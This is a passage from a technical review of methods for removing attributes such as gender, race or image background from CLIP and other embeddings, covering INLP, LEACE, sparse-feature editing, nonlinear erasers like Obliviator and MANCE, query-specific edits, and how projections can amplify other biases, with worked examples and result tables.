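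CLIP's training gives some reason to expect a mismatch. Its loss compares images only with texts, so it sets no target for the distance between two texts, as *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) traces the modality gap to the same loss, which pushes unpaired images and texts apart. Schrodi and colleagues varied how many attributes the captions mentioned and concluded that the gap arises because captions leave out most of what an image shows.

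The loss uses texts only to score images, so training should make "water minus land" a good set of weights for recognising water. The best weights for this generally differ from the difference of means. In the two-coordinate example, they are proportional to (3, 40) because the second coordinate has so little noise, and their cosine with δ is only 0.21. A prompt that is better for recognising the background is therefore not necessarily a better direction to project out.

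Rewording prompts has had mixed effects. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) averaged many phrasings of the spurious attribute in a method that shifts embeddings instead of projecting them. This barely changed one version's results on CelebA. In another version, worst-group accuracy rose from 78.5% to 79.1% with one encoder and from 78.5% to 81.9% with a second.

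Another option is to take the directions from images and use text only to identify them. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) learns a set of concept vectors from image embeddings and compares each with descriptions that combine a type of bird with a background. If the descriptions closest to a vector share a background but name different types of bird, the method treats the vector as spurious and sets its coefficient to zero in every image.

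### Iterative nullspace projection

With attribute labels for the images, a user can let a classifier find the directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020 for text embeddings, works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings.
2. Take its weight vector, or all of its weight vectors if the attribute has more than two values.
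3. Project every embedding onto the space perpendicular to those weights.
4. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until accuracy reaches chance or a set number of rounds is over.

INLP removes the direction of a classifier's weights rather than the difference of means, which can make it slow. In the two-coordinate example, the first round removes the direction (3, 40), and a new probe still reaches 93.1% accuracy. Removing the mean difference (3, 0.4) would have reduced accuracy to 50% in one step.

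*LEACE* (2023) reports how many dimensions two methods deleted when used to remove a word's part of speech, an attribute with 18 possible values, from the 768-number embeddings of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17. After INLP, a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

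### LEACE's theorem and formula

The theorem behind LEACE states that three conditions are equivalent: for any convex loss, no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess; all attribute groups have the same mean embedding; and every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with the attribute.

If all groups have the same mean, a linear predictor can do no better than a constant one under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the predictor's average loss over each group is at least its loss at the group's mean. Because the groups share that mean, always outputting the predictor's value there would do at least as well.

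An edit of the form Px + b therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0, where Σ_XZ is the covariance between embedding and attribute. For a binary attribute coded 0 and 1, Σ_XZ equals p(1 − p)δ, where p is the share of one group and δ is the difference between the group means. P only has to map δ to zero, so removing one direction is enough, however many dimensions the embedding has. For an attribute with k values, at most k − 1 directions need to be removed.

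Many matrices meet this condition, and LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared change to the embeddings:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean embedding, W is the whitening matrix (which rescales the data so that its variance is 1 in every direction), W⁺ reverses the whitening, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ. LEACE centres and whitens the embedding, finds the component that covaries with the attribute, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it. He and colleagues note that, for a binary attribute, this removes at most one direction in the whitened coordinates.

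In the binary case, if the covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings is invertible, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE measures the attribute with weights proportional to those of the best linear probe, then subtracts the resulting multiple of the mean difference. An ordinary projection uses the same vector to measure the attribute and to remove it. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are identical when the covariance is the identity matrix and the mean is zero. In the two-coordinate example with equal groups, both reduce the probe's accuracy to 50%, but the mean squared change is 2.66 with LEACE and 3.27 with the projection.

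*LEACE* also tests erasure on BERT embeddings of short biographies. After erasure, a new logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The guarantee holds for the means of the data used for fitting, and new images have slightly different means. Suppose the embeddings have 512 coordinates with equal noise, the true means are three standard deviations apart, and the fitting data has 1,000 images in each group. The error in the estimated mean difference is then about √(2 × 512/1,000) ≈ 1.01 standard deviations long, so the estimated difference has a cosine of about 0.95 with the true one. A probe trained on enough separate data could still reach 68% accuracy on new images. With 10,000 fitting images in each group, it could reach 56%.

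The fitted direction also depends on the mix of images. Most water scenes in the Waterbirds training set show waterbirds, so the fitted mean difference includes part of the difference between the birds. That part is absent in the balanced test set, so the fitted direction no longer matches the mean difference there. SPLINCE, a later variant, also requires the covariance between the embedding and the class to stay the same. Neither SPLINCE nor the original method stops a nonlinear probe from using differences other than those between means.

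Even on the fitting data, the theorem concerns average convex loss, not the accuracy of every threshold. Suppose two groups are equally large. In one, two thirds of people score −1 and the rest score 2, while everyone in the other scores 0. Both means are 0, so logistic regression does no better than a constant prediction, but a threshold at −0.5 classifies five sixths of people correctly. He et al. make a similar point about AUROC, which can also differ from 0.5 when the means are equal.

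### From single coordinates to a subspace

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* applies INLP to CLIP's joint embeddings. Its method, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), therefore uses directions fitted to labels. The paper responds to Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID), proposed by Jung and colleagues in 2024. SFID trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the attribute, and picks the 100 coordinates that the forest relies on most. It then replaces each of these coordinates with its average over the images the forest was least certain about.

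The SPD paper criticises SFID on three counts, using the 512 coordinates of CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder and the FairFace photographs. The first is that different attributes share coordinates. Of the 100 coordinates selected for each attribute, gender and race share 37, age and gender 31, and age and race 20. The paper calls this severe, but two random sets of 100 would share about 19.5, so the overlap between age and race is about what chance would produce.

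The paper also finds that the important coordinates change between datasets. The top 50 coordinates for gender in FairFace and the top 50 in FACET, a set of photographs labelled by occupation, have only 24 in common. That is well above the five expected by chance, but about half of the replaced coordinates would be the wrong ones for the second dataset. The most serious criticism is that SFID leaves the attribute almost as readable as before, as the table below shows.

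SPD instead deletes a chosen number of INLP directions, then adds back the average component of low-confidence images in the deleted subspace. This component is the same for every image, so it cannot help a probe, but it can affect zero-shot scores. Adding it raised accuracy on FACET from 50.2% to 51.4% with ResNet-50.

The table gives the accuracy of a new linear probe for the removed attribute, in percent.

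| Removed attribute | Unedited | SFID | SPD, 1 direction | SPD, 5 directions | SPD, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (7 groups) | 71.4 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 27.5 | 19.1 |
| Gender (2 groups) | 94.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 67.7 | 59.3 |
| Age (9 groups) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 30.0 | 29.6 |

If all groups were equally large, chance accuracy would be 14.3% for race, 50% for gender and 11.1% for age. But FairFace's age groups are far from equal, so always guessing the largest one probably scores close to the 30% accuracy that remains after removing five directions.

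The paper infers from the column for one direction that the attribute information is spread over several directions. A classifier can use several directions, but LEACE's theorem shows that, for gender, deleting the single mean difference would have made the attribute linearly unreadable on the fitting data. Removing one INLP direction fails because that direction is a classifier's weight vector, as in the two-coordinate example. These results therefore fit the view that the attribute is linear, and they are better evidence about INLP's choice of directions than about how many directions must be removed.

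Deleting more directions also damages other attributes. When SPD deleted five directions, probes for the other attributes mostly lost less than a point. Deleting ten race directions lowered the gender probe from 94.7% to 68.3% and the age probe from 60.2% to 47.5%. Deleting ten age directions left the gender probe at 55.5%, lower than deleting ten gender directions did. This may be because one INLP round for a nine-valued attribute can delete several directions, so the counts may not be comparable.

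Text-to-image search also gained little from removing more than five directions. With ResNet-50 on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, the correct image came first for 57.2% of captions before editing, 57.0% after removing five directions and 55.3% after removing ten. Gender skew in the top 100 results fell from 0.188 to 0.118 with five directions removed and was 0.117 with ten. The standard deviations of the skew are about 0.08 to 0.10, so the exact ranking of the settings is uncertain.

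In zero-shot classification on FACET, ViT-B/32 predicts each occupation at different rates for different demographic groups. SPD reduced the average gap from 11.6 to 9.9 points, and SFID reduced it to 10.2. A probe can still predict gender from SFID's embeddings with 94% accuracy, which is good evidence for the previous section's claim that an edit can change a classifier's decisions while leaving the attribute in the embedding.

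### Removing identity from face embeddings

The most favourable evidence for linear removal concerns personal identity, an attribute with thousands of values. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove identity from the embeddings of CLIP and three image-only encoders. They work at Persona, an identity-verification company that wants to find reused backgrounds and forged documents without recognising faces.

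They fit their projection using labels and only means. They average each person's embeddings, subtract the overall average, and use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which people differ. They then project out the top directions and rescale the embeddings to length 1. In their CLIP illustration, this removes 192 of 512 dimensions.

To test the projection, George and colleagues trained a linear verifier to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They tested it on people who were not in the training data, with a threshold that allowed about one false match in 10,000 pairs. They report that the projection reduced linear verification of identity to close to chance and kept most of the embeddings' usefulness for tasks that don't involve identity. A projection fitted on one collection of faces also worked on another with minor losses.

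The transfer to new people matters because LEACE's theorem doesn't cover people whose means weren't used in the fit. It suggests that the directions in which some people differ also cover most of the differences between others. However, even before the projection, this strict test found little identity information in the encoders' embeddings, though it found more in CLIP's than in the others'. A test that counts only very confident matches can also miss weaker identity information. The projection reduced performance only slightly on the tasks tested, but it deletes more than a third of the dimensions, so the loss may be larger on other tasks.

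### Editing sparse features of the text

Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) object in *SEM* that a single linear direction is too simple a model of gender or ethnicity. Their method, Sparse Embedding Modulation, edits text embeddings using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features out of many. Theirs learned 16,384 features from 8.5 million captions.

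For a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", SEM gives every feature two scores between 0 and 1. The content score is the share of 328 varied neutral prompts on which the feature is less active than on this one. The bias score is high if the feature is much more active for one group, such as women, than for both the neutral prompts and the other groups. SEM multiplies the feature's activity by

M = (1 + content score − bias score)²

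and adds (1 − M) times its typical activity on neutral prompts. It then converts the features back into an embedding. Each feature still contributes a fixed direction, so SEM differs from a projection mainly in choosing, for each prompt, which directions to change and by how much.

To measure how entangled profession and gender are, Guimard and colleagues wrote prompts for every combination of 100 professions, each gender or race, and 20 sentence templates. They trained a linear probe to recognise the profession, then a second probe to predict gender from the first probe's 100 output scores. With ViT-B/16, the second probe reached 92.3% on CLIP embeddings and 80.0% on sparse features. For race, it reached 95.7% and 75.5%.

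They interpret the lower figures as better separation. But 100 scores computed linearly from a 512-number embedding can retain much of its information. The first probe wasn't trained to discard gender, which a probe could predict from the original embeddings with 100% accuracy. A high score for the second probe is therefore weak evidence that the two attributes can't be separated linearly.

Guimard and colleagues also measured how much an edit distorts prompts. After the plain projection, "a photo of a female doctor" and its male counterpart had an average cosine similarity of 0.415 with the unedited "a photo of a doctor", compared with 0.878 after SEM. Much of the plain projection's distortion probably comes from projecting out whole prompts instead of the differences between them.

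SEM doesn't edit images, so its main results concern zero-shot decisions, not leakage. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last row comes from a separate test in which SEM weakens bias features without strengthening content features.

| Text edit | CelebA, ViT-B/16 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 78.0 | 25.0 | 39.6 |
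| Plain projection | 60.9 | 78.5 | 28.8 | 47.7 |
| Calibrated projection | 61.9 | 81.4 | 37.1 | 48.2 |
| SEM with bias prompts | 70.9 | 82.4 | 43.0 | 63.1 |
| SEM with bias prompts and paraphrases | 71.8 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 68.4 |
| SEM with bias prompts, no strengthening | 75.0 | 81.2 | 8.1 | 44.5 |

PRISM-mini matched the plain projection exactly on both datasets. This supports the earlier suspicion that its advantage in the tests by Molahasani and colleagues came from the wording of its prompts.

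Full SEM clearly beats both projections on Waterbirds, but most of that gain comes from strengthening the class features (last row), as it came from boosting for RoboShot on some datasets. Without this strengthening, SEM does worse than the plain projection on Waterbirds with both encoders, and far worse than the unedited classifier with ViT-B/16. On CelebA, weakening the bias features alone beats the plain projection with both encoders. Sparse features thus seem to work better than a single text-defined direction for reducing gender bias, but not for reducing background bias.

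## The view that the attribute also survives in nonlinear form

LEACE gives both attribute groups the same mean embedding, but groups with the same mean can still differ in spread or shape, and a nonlinear probe can use those differences. If CLIP encodes background or gender partly through spread or shape, removing a better-chosen direction will not stop the leakage. Researchers who hold this view replace the single projection with edits that target the whole distribution, or with projections whose direction changes with each input.

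### Equal means that hide nothing

Let the attribute a be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let s be +1 or −1 at random, and let the embedding be (a, a·s). Images without the attribute all lie at (0, 0), and images with it lie at (1, 1) or (1, −1). The attribute could be water in the background, with s indicating whether the water is ocean or lake. Land images show neither, so their second coordinate is 0, midway between the values for ocean and lake.

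The group means are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the mean difference δ is (1, 0). The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so LEACE edits only the first one, replacing it with its average, ½. The second coordinate remains 0 for land images and +1 or −1 for water images. Both groups now have the same mean, and no linear predictor has a lower average convex loss than a constant guess. But the absolute value of the second coordinate is 0 for land and 1 for water, so a probe with two thresholds classifies every image correctly.

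Equalising the variances as well would solve this case but not every case. Suppose a coordinate x is −1 for half the images in one group and +1 for the other half. In the second group, x is 0 for three quarters of the images, −2 for an eighth and +2 for an eighth. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so a predictor that combines x and x² linearly does no better than a constant. But a probe that checks whether the absolute value of x is 1 tells the groups apart without error. To hide an attribute from every possible probe, an edit has to make the two groups' distributions identical.

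That can destroy other information. In the water example, all land images share one point, so any fixed rule that hides the background must also send ocean and lake images to a single point, which erases the difference between them. Real land images are spread out, so an edit may be able to hide the background while losing less.

### Boundary projection

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extend INLP from linear probes to neural networks. Their method, Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP), trains a small network whose score f(x) is positive for one group and negative for the other. It then moves every embedding to

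x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

and repeats the process with a newly trained network. The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If f were linear around x, the step would land exactly on the network's decision boundary, where it cannot tell the groups apart. For a linear probe without a constant term, the formula reduces to the ordinary projection that INLP uses.

In the water example after LEACE, take f = |x₂| − ½, where x₂ is the second coordinate, and give the land images a little random noise around 0. The step moves ocean images from 1 to ½ and lake images from −1 to −½. Land images go to ½ or −½, depending on the sign of their noise. If the signs are evenly split, the step hides the background and keeps ocean and lake distinct. If three quarters of the land images have positive noise, more of them end up at ½ than at −½, and a new probe can predict the background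 with 62.5% accuracy.

IGBP therefore stops the current network from detecting the attribute but does not guarantee that another probe will fail. Iskander and colleagues tested it on GloVe word embeddings using a support vector machine with a radial kernel, a kind of probe that IGBP had not trained against. This probe recovered gender with 69.9% accuracy after IGBP and 94.4% after INLP. A linear probe reached only about 55 to 57% after either method, so a linear test would not have revealed the difference.

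### Density matching

LEOPARD, which Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduce in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, keeps the orthogonal projection but chooses it by comparing whole distributions. Its measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ come from one group, y and y′ come from the other, and E denotes an average. The function k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. MMD² compares similarity within the groups to similarity between them, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. LEOPARD uses gradient descent to find an r-dimensional subspace in which MMD² is small, and deletes everything outside that subspace. A "cascaded" version first equalises the group means with a LEACE-based projection, because the search alone can leave a strong linear signal.

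If the search reached exactly zero, no probe of any kind could recover the attribute. In practice, it works with a finite sample and stops above zero. On BERT embeddings of biographies, cascaded LEOPARD kept 150 of 768 dimensions. A new neural network then predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender, but accuracy in predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. In the LEACE paper's test on biographies, profession accuracy fell by only two points, but LEACE does not protect against nonlinear probes.

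LEOPARD uses a projection, so it can remove information only by deleting whole dimensions. In the water example, it would have to delete both coordinates. For the dialect of tweets, which the dataset labels as race, a probe still predicted the label with 57.2% accuracy (chance is 50%) when only 15 dimensions remained. Saillenfest and Lemberger accept this as a limit of linear edits for attributes that an encoder stores nonlinearly.

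### Reducing dependence with kernels

A kernel lets a method use a very large set of nonlinear functions of the embedding without computing each one. Earlier kernel erasers applied linear erasure to the values of those functions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this stops only predictors that are linear in those functions. In the example with equal variances, for instance, x and x² reveal nothing, but the absolute value does. In the GloVe test by Iskander and colleagues, the radial-kernel probe still recovered gender with 96.2% accuracy after one such eraser was applied.

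Obliviator instead minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the edited embedding and functions of the attribute. For suitable kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when the two are independent. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a neural network to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute, while keeping the output dependent on the original embedding and, if labels exist, on the class.
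2. Find functions of the output that have zero covariance with the attribute on the sample and correlate strongly with what should be kept. Their values are the input for the next round.

The guarantee against all probes requires an HSIC of zero on the true distribution, but the method can only estimate HSIC from a sample. Still, on several sets of text embeddings, Akbari and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their best nonlinear probe to close to the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. In two of their set-ups, probe accuracy after the best competing method remained 8 to 14 points above that rate. They also found that erasure reduced accuracy on the main task more when the sample was skewed, which is a concern for skewed training sets like that of Waterbirds.

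Obliviator's output can have a different number of coordinates from its input, so an edited CLIP image may no longer be comparable with text prompts. FairerCLIP avoids this by learning one function for images and another for texts. With u for the edited image, t for the edited text, Y for the class and Z for the attribute, Dehdashtian and colleagues maximise

Dep(u, Y) − τ₁Dep(u, Z) + Dep(t, Y) − τ₂Dep(t, Z) + τ₃Dep(u, t)

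where Dep measures dependence and the τ values are weights. The last term keeps images and texts aligned. When one of the two functions is fixed, the best choice for the other comes from an eigenvalue problem, so the method alternates between them.

Dehdashtian and colleagues state that Dep = 0 implies independence, but for a binary attribute it shows only that the groups have equal means in every coordinate of u. This is because Dep(u, Z) sums the squared covariances between each coordinate of u and functions of Z, and equal means make all of these zero. The second coordinate of the water example meets this condition, yet the background can still be predicted from it. FairerCLIP is therefore a nonlinear edit whose objective is linear guardedness. This may be enough for zero-shot classification, which is linear, but a new nonlinear probe could still recover the attribute.

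FairerCLIP can take its attribute labels from CLIP's predictions. The user's text then supplies noisy labels instead of a direction, which makes this version of FairerCLIP the closest of these methods to text-defined removal.

### MANCE and 40 attributes of faces

The broadest comparison of these erasers on CLIP images comes from Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*. Their hypothesis is that real embeddings lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that edits along this surface do less collateral damage than edits that leave it. Each of MANCE's 60 rounds works as follows:

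1. Train a neural probe for the attribute, or reuse the current one. MANCE trains a new probe every eight rounds.
2. For each embedding, find its nearest neighbours among the unedited embeddings and compute the main directions in which they vary. These approximate the surface near that point.
3. Take the gradient of the probe's score, keep only the part that lies in those directions, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
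4. Reduce the embedding's component along the resulting direction, moving it by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

The variant MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then projects out the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most.

Avitan and colleagues removed each of the 40 attributes labelled in CelebA, such as "male", "smiling" or "wearing lipstick", from CLIP ViT-B/32 image features. They measured leakage as the accuracy of a new neural probe minus the majority-class rate. To measure damage, they trained probes for five other attributes and averaged the change in accuracy, first for the five most correlated with the target and then separately for the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated included lipstick (0.80) and heavy makeup (0.68), and the least correlated included narrow eyes and blurry photographs (both 0.02).

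The table shows average leakage in percentage points when the control attributes may lose at most one or three points of accuracy. The number in brackets is how many of the 40 attributes the method could edit within that limit, and the average covers only those.

| Method | Least correlated controls, 1 point | Least correlated controls, 3 points | Most correlated controls, 1 point | Most correlated controls, 3 points |
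|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 6.6 (39) | 6.4 (40) | 3.9 (20) | 6.2 (37) |
| INLP | 5.5 (40) | 5.5 (40) | 5.8 (40) | 5.6 (40) |
| IGBP | 5.8 (36) | 5.3 (40) | 7.0 (40) | 5.6 (40) |
| Obliviator | 0.0 (15) | 0.0 (29) | 0.0 (2) | 0.0 (15) |
| MANCE | 1.2 (40) | 1.3 (40) | 4.3 (40) | 2.9 (40) |
| MANCE++ | 0.7 (39) | 0.0 (40) | 0.5 (19) | 2.6 (34) |

LEACE, INLP and IGBP leave about 4 to 7 points of leakage. Obliviator leaves none, but it often has to exceed the damage limit to do so. MANCE++ keeps far more attributes within the limit at similar leakage, though its lead is smaller when the limit is looser. With a five-point limit and the most correlated controls, MANCE++ brings 33 attributes to chance and Obliviator brings 30.

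The averages hide large differences between attributes. After LEACE, leakage is 37.3 points for "male", 40.0 for lipstick and 30.3 for smiling. Since the majority rate of a binary attribute is at least 50%, the probe still identified gender with at least 87% accuracy. For 12 other attributes, including baldness and moustaches, leakage is exactly zero. Few celebrities are bald, so always answering "not bald" is nearly always right, and a probe can hardly beat that accuracy even if the embeddings still encode baldness.

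The results for gender also depend heavily on the controls. With the least correlated controls, MANCE++ reduced leakage for "male" from 37.3 points to zero. With the most correlated controls, which included lipstick, makeup and beards, MANCE++ removed none of that leakage when damage to the controls was limited to three or five points, and Obliviator had no result within either limit.

The LEACE results are good evidence that part of the attribute survives in nonlinear form. LEACE leaves no linear signal in the images it is fitted to. The new probe trains on those images, so it has to rely on nonlinear differences. INLP can leave linear as well as nonlinear information, so its results are harder to interpret. He et al. also found substantial leakage after LEACE, with a conditional AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes and four encoders.

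Differences in variance explain only a little of the leakage. Projecting out the two directions where the variances differ most lowered average leakage on CelebA from 6.4 to 5.1 points. The result varied more in Avitan and colleagues' tests on 13 language models. For sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated views), the same step reduced probe accuracy from 69.3% to 56.3%, much as it would in the water example. Always guessing the most common class would score 56.0%. For gender in biographies, accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 68.7%, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the most common class.

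The exact figures for CelebA are less certain. Avitan and colleagues used 1,200 training, 300 validation and 300 test images per attribute. Erasers fitted to 1,200 images with 768 coordinates each may work less well on new images. With 300 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 points. For iterative methods, they also reported the best round on those same test images, which favours methods with many rounds.

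All leakage figures come from one type of probe, a two-layer network with 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps. MANCE edits the embeddings against a larger network of the same kind. Zero leakage means the test network did no better than the majority rate, but a nearest-neighbour or radial-kernel probe might do better. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements under a fixed probe are not a guarantee.

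Their evidence for the manifold hypothesis is also weaker than they suggest. They compare MANCE++ with a version that ignores the surface, which did worse in nearly every test. But this version also drops the limit on how far each embedding may move and uses one global step size taken from the language-model experiments. It could have done worse because its steps were too large, rather than because the embeddings left the surface.

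### A different direction for each query

In *BendVLM*, Gerych and colleagues argue that the nonlinearity is in how the attribute relates to the class. They argue that the edit that removes gender from "nurse" probably does not remove it from "handyman", so one global direction cannot work for both.

To apply the two-coordinate example to this claim, let a be gender and s be occupation, with s = +1 for nurse and −1 for handyman. The gender direction is then (1, 1) among nurses and (1, −1) among handymen. Because these directions are perpendicular, projecting out the nurses' direction removes all gender information for nurses and none for handymen. Projecting out the average direction, (1, 0), leaves only the coordinate a·s, which holds half of the squared gender difference in each occupation. A linear probe can still recover gender from that coordinate within either occupation, but a probe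 must be nonlinear to recover it without error across both. Projecting out both occupations' directions removes the whole plane.

BendVLM edits the embedding of each text query in two steps. In the first step, a language model inserts the attribute into the query, for example "a picture of a male nurse" and "a picture of a female nurse". Gerych and colleagues subtract the original query's embedding from the embedding of each new query. They then project the original embedding off the span of these differences and the embeddings of general prompts such as "a picture of a man".

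They prove that this doesn't generally make the query equally similar to relevant images of men and women, so the second step uses images with gender labels. It takes the 100 images of each gender closest to the query and computes the two mean embeddings, μ₁ and μ₂. It then makes the smallest change to the query that gives it the same average similarity to both groups. Their formula for this change simplifies to

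z − (z·d / d·d)d, with d = μ₁ − μ₂

followed by rescaling to length 1. For a binary attribute, the second step is therefore an ordinary projection along a label-fitted direction. BendVLM is nonlinear only in that the directions change with the query.

Gerych and colleagues tested it on image searches for negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". The table gives gender skew (MaxSkew), measured here against each gender's share of the dataset, so 0 means the results match the dataset.

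| Dataset and encoder | Unedited | Plain projection | Calibrated projection | BendVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.308 | 0.384 | 0.447 | 0.097 |
| UTKFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.166 | 0.200 | 0.166 | 0.067 |
| FairFace, ViT-B/16 | 0.338 | 0.520 | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| FairFace, ViT-L/14 | 0.300 | 0.155 | 0.166 | 0.086 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/16 | 0.749 | 0.284 | 0.296 | 0.139 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 0.702 | 0.291 | 0.223 | 0.217 |

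The plain projection, which uses one global set of text-defined directions, increased the skew in three of the six cases. BendVLM had the lowest skew in all six. It also had the lowest skew in four tests on race, though the improvement there was smaller. On FairFace with ViT-L/14, for example, racial skew was 0.772 before editing, 0.744 after the plain projection and 0.462 after BendVLM.

These results are weak evidence that the right text-defined direction depends on the query. BendVLM uses labelled images from the same dataset as the searches and the two projections don't, so the labels alone might account for its lead. A direct test would be to compare BendVLM's first step with a global projection, or to measure the cosine between the gender directions for "nurse" and "handyman".

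One experiment tests the two steps separately, but it measures racial skew after gender is removed from queries about hair colour. This skew was 0.61 before editing, 0.83 after the plain projection, 0.87 after BendVLM's text step alone and 0.59 after its image step alone. (The table's column headings appear to be swapped, because the other measure it reports can never exceed MaxSkew.) The query-specific text step caused at least as much collateral damage here as the global projection.

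### What carries over to text-defined removal

None of these experiments used a nonlinear probe trained on CLIP image embeddings after a purely text-defined projection, and published tests of this kind appear to be rare or nonexistent. RoboShot applies such a projection to image embeddings, but Adila and colleagues trained no attribute probe, and BendVLM edits only queries. The closest precedent is Gonen and Goldberg's word-embedding test, in which a nonlinear classifier still recovered most gender associations after the projection.

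Some of the evidence from label-fitted methods also applies to text-defined directions. If a text-defined direction were exactly parallel to the mean difference δ, projecting it out would delete the same direction as LEACE, and the two results would differ only in how they arrange the rest. A linear map plus a constant turns either result into the other, so a sufficiently flexible probe would recover the attribute equally well from both. Even a direction parallel to δ would therefore not prevent nonlinear leakage, and a direction not parallel to δ would leave linear leakage as well. Projecting out more text-defined directions could reduce the nonlinear leakage but would also remove more dimensions.

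CLIP's joint embeddings can also leak the attribute through their length, because it is always 1 before the projection. If x is an embedding and v is a direction of length 1, projecting out v leaves a squared length of 1 − (x·v)², so the size of the deleted component, though not its sign, can be calculated from what remains. Suppose this component were 0.3 for water images and 0.1 for land images. Their lengths after the projection would be 0.954 and 0.995, and a nonlinear probe that measures length could separate them without error. If the components were 0.2 and −0.2, the lengths would be equal and the probe could not separate them. Scaling the edited embeddings back to length 1, as RoboShot does, removes this leak.

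The amounts of leakage that Avitan and colleagues measured do not carry over to the joint embeddings. Their study used 768 pooled features per image, taken before the linear map into the joint space, which has only 512 dimensions for this encoder. That map may discard some of the nonlinear information about an attribute, so the leakage of 37 points for gender after LEACE could be smaller in the joint space.

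## The view that deletion harms concepts and tasks nobody named

Removing gender from the query "a photo of a friendly person" also changes how the query compares with images on attributes the user never mentioned, such as race. In *WRING Out the Bias*, Gerych and colleagues argue that projection tends to strengthen the bias on these other attributes. They call this the whac-a-mole dilemma, Li and colleagues' 2023 term for the way classifiers rely more on one shortcut when training suppresses another. Nobody can list every attribute in advance, as Gerych and colleagues point out, so the harm may go unnoticed. Other researchers have measured losses on ordinary tasks, such as recognising cars or food, after edits aimed at gender.

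### The amplification factor

Let v be the query's embedding and Pv the part of it that lies in the removed subspace, so that v − Pv is what the edit keeps. (P is therefore the complement of the projection matrix defined earlier.) Let d₁ and d₂ be the embeddings of two groups of another attribute, such as labradors and pit bulls, both of length 1. Gerych and colleagues define the query's bias as its cosine similarity with d₁ minus its cosine similarity with d₂:

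bias before = v·(d₁ − d₂) / ‖v‖

After the projection, v − Pv takes the place of v in both the dot product and the length. Separating the two parts of the dot product gives

bias after = (‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖) × bias before − Pv·(d₁ − d₂) / ‖v − Pv‖

The factor in front of the old bias is greater than 1 whenever the projection removes anything, because v − Pv is shorter than v. The second term can raise or lower the bias, depending on which group the removed part favoured.

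Suppose v has length 1 and its component in the removed subspace has length 0.6. The remainder then has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so rescaling it to length 1 multiplies it by 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the query's bias towards labradors was 0.04 and the removed part favoured neither breed, the bias grows to 0.05. If the removed part supplied 0.02 of the 0.04, the new bias is (0.04 − 0.02) × 1.25 = 0.025. If the removed part favoured pit bulls by 0.02, the new bias is (0.04 + 0.02) × 1.25 = 0.075. In this example, the bias towards labradors can shrink only if the removed part supplied more than a fifth of it.

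The factor is largest when the removed subspace contains content that many prompts share. Chuang and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.75 between the landbird prompt and land prompts, so projecting out whole land prompts multiplies the landbird prompt's remaining similarities by at least 1.5. If the projection removes only a difference between prompts, and the query's component along that difference is 0.1, the factor is 1.005.

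When the two attributes occupy perpendicular subspaces, the second term is zero and the bias always grows. Gerych and colleagues expect this to be common, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The largest average cosine they report between the directions of different attributes is 0.026 for each of two face datasets, 0.024 for a dog dataset and 0.23 for a clothing dataset. The values for the two face datasets agree to four decimal places although their photographs differ, which suggests that these cosines come from shared text prompts. Average image embeddings are unlikely to be perpendicular, because the averages for men and for white people both include whatever all the photographs have in common.

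### Why the factor alone cannot reorder images

An image search with one query ranks images by their scores, so dividing every score by 0.8 does not change the order. The amplification factor by itself therefore has no effect on the search results, but it can matter in zero-shot classification, where each class prompt has its own factor.

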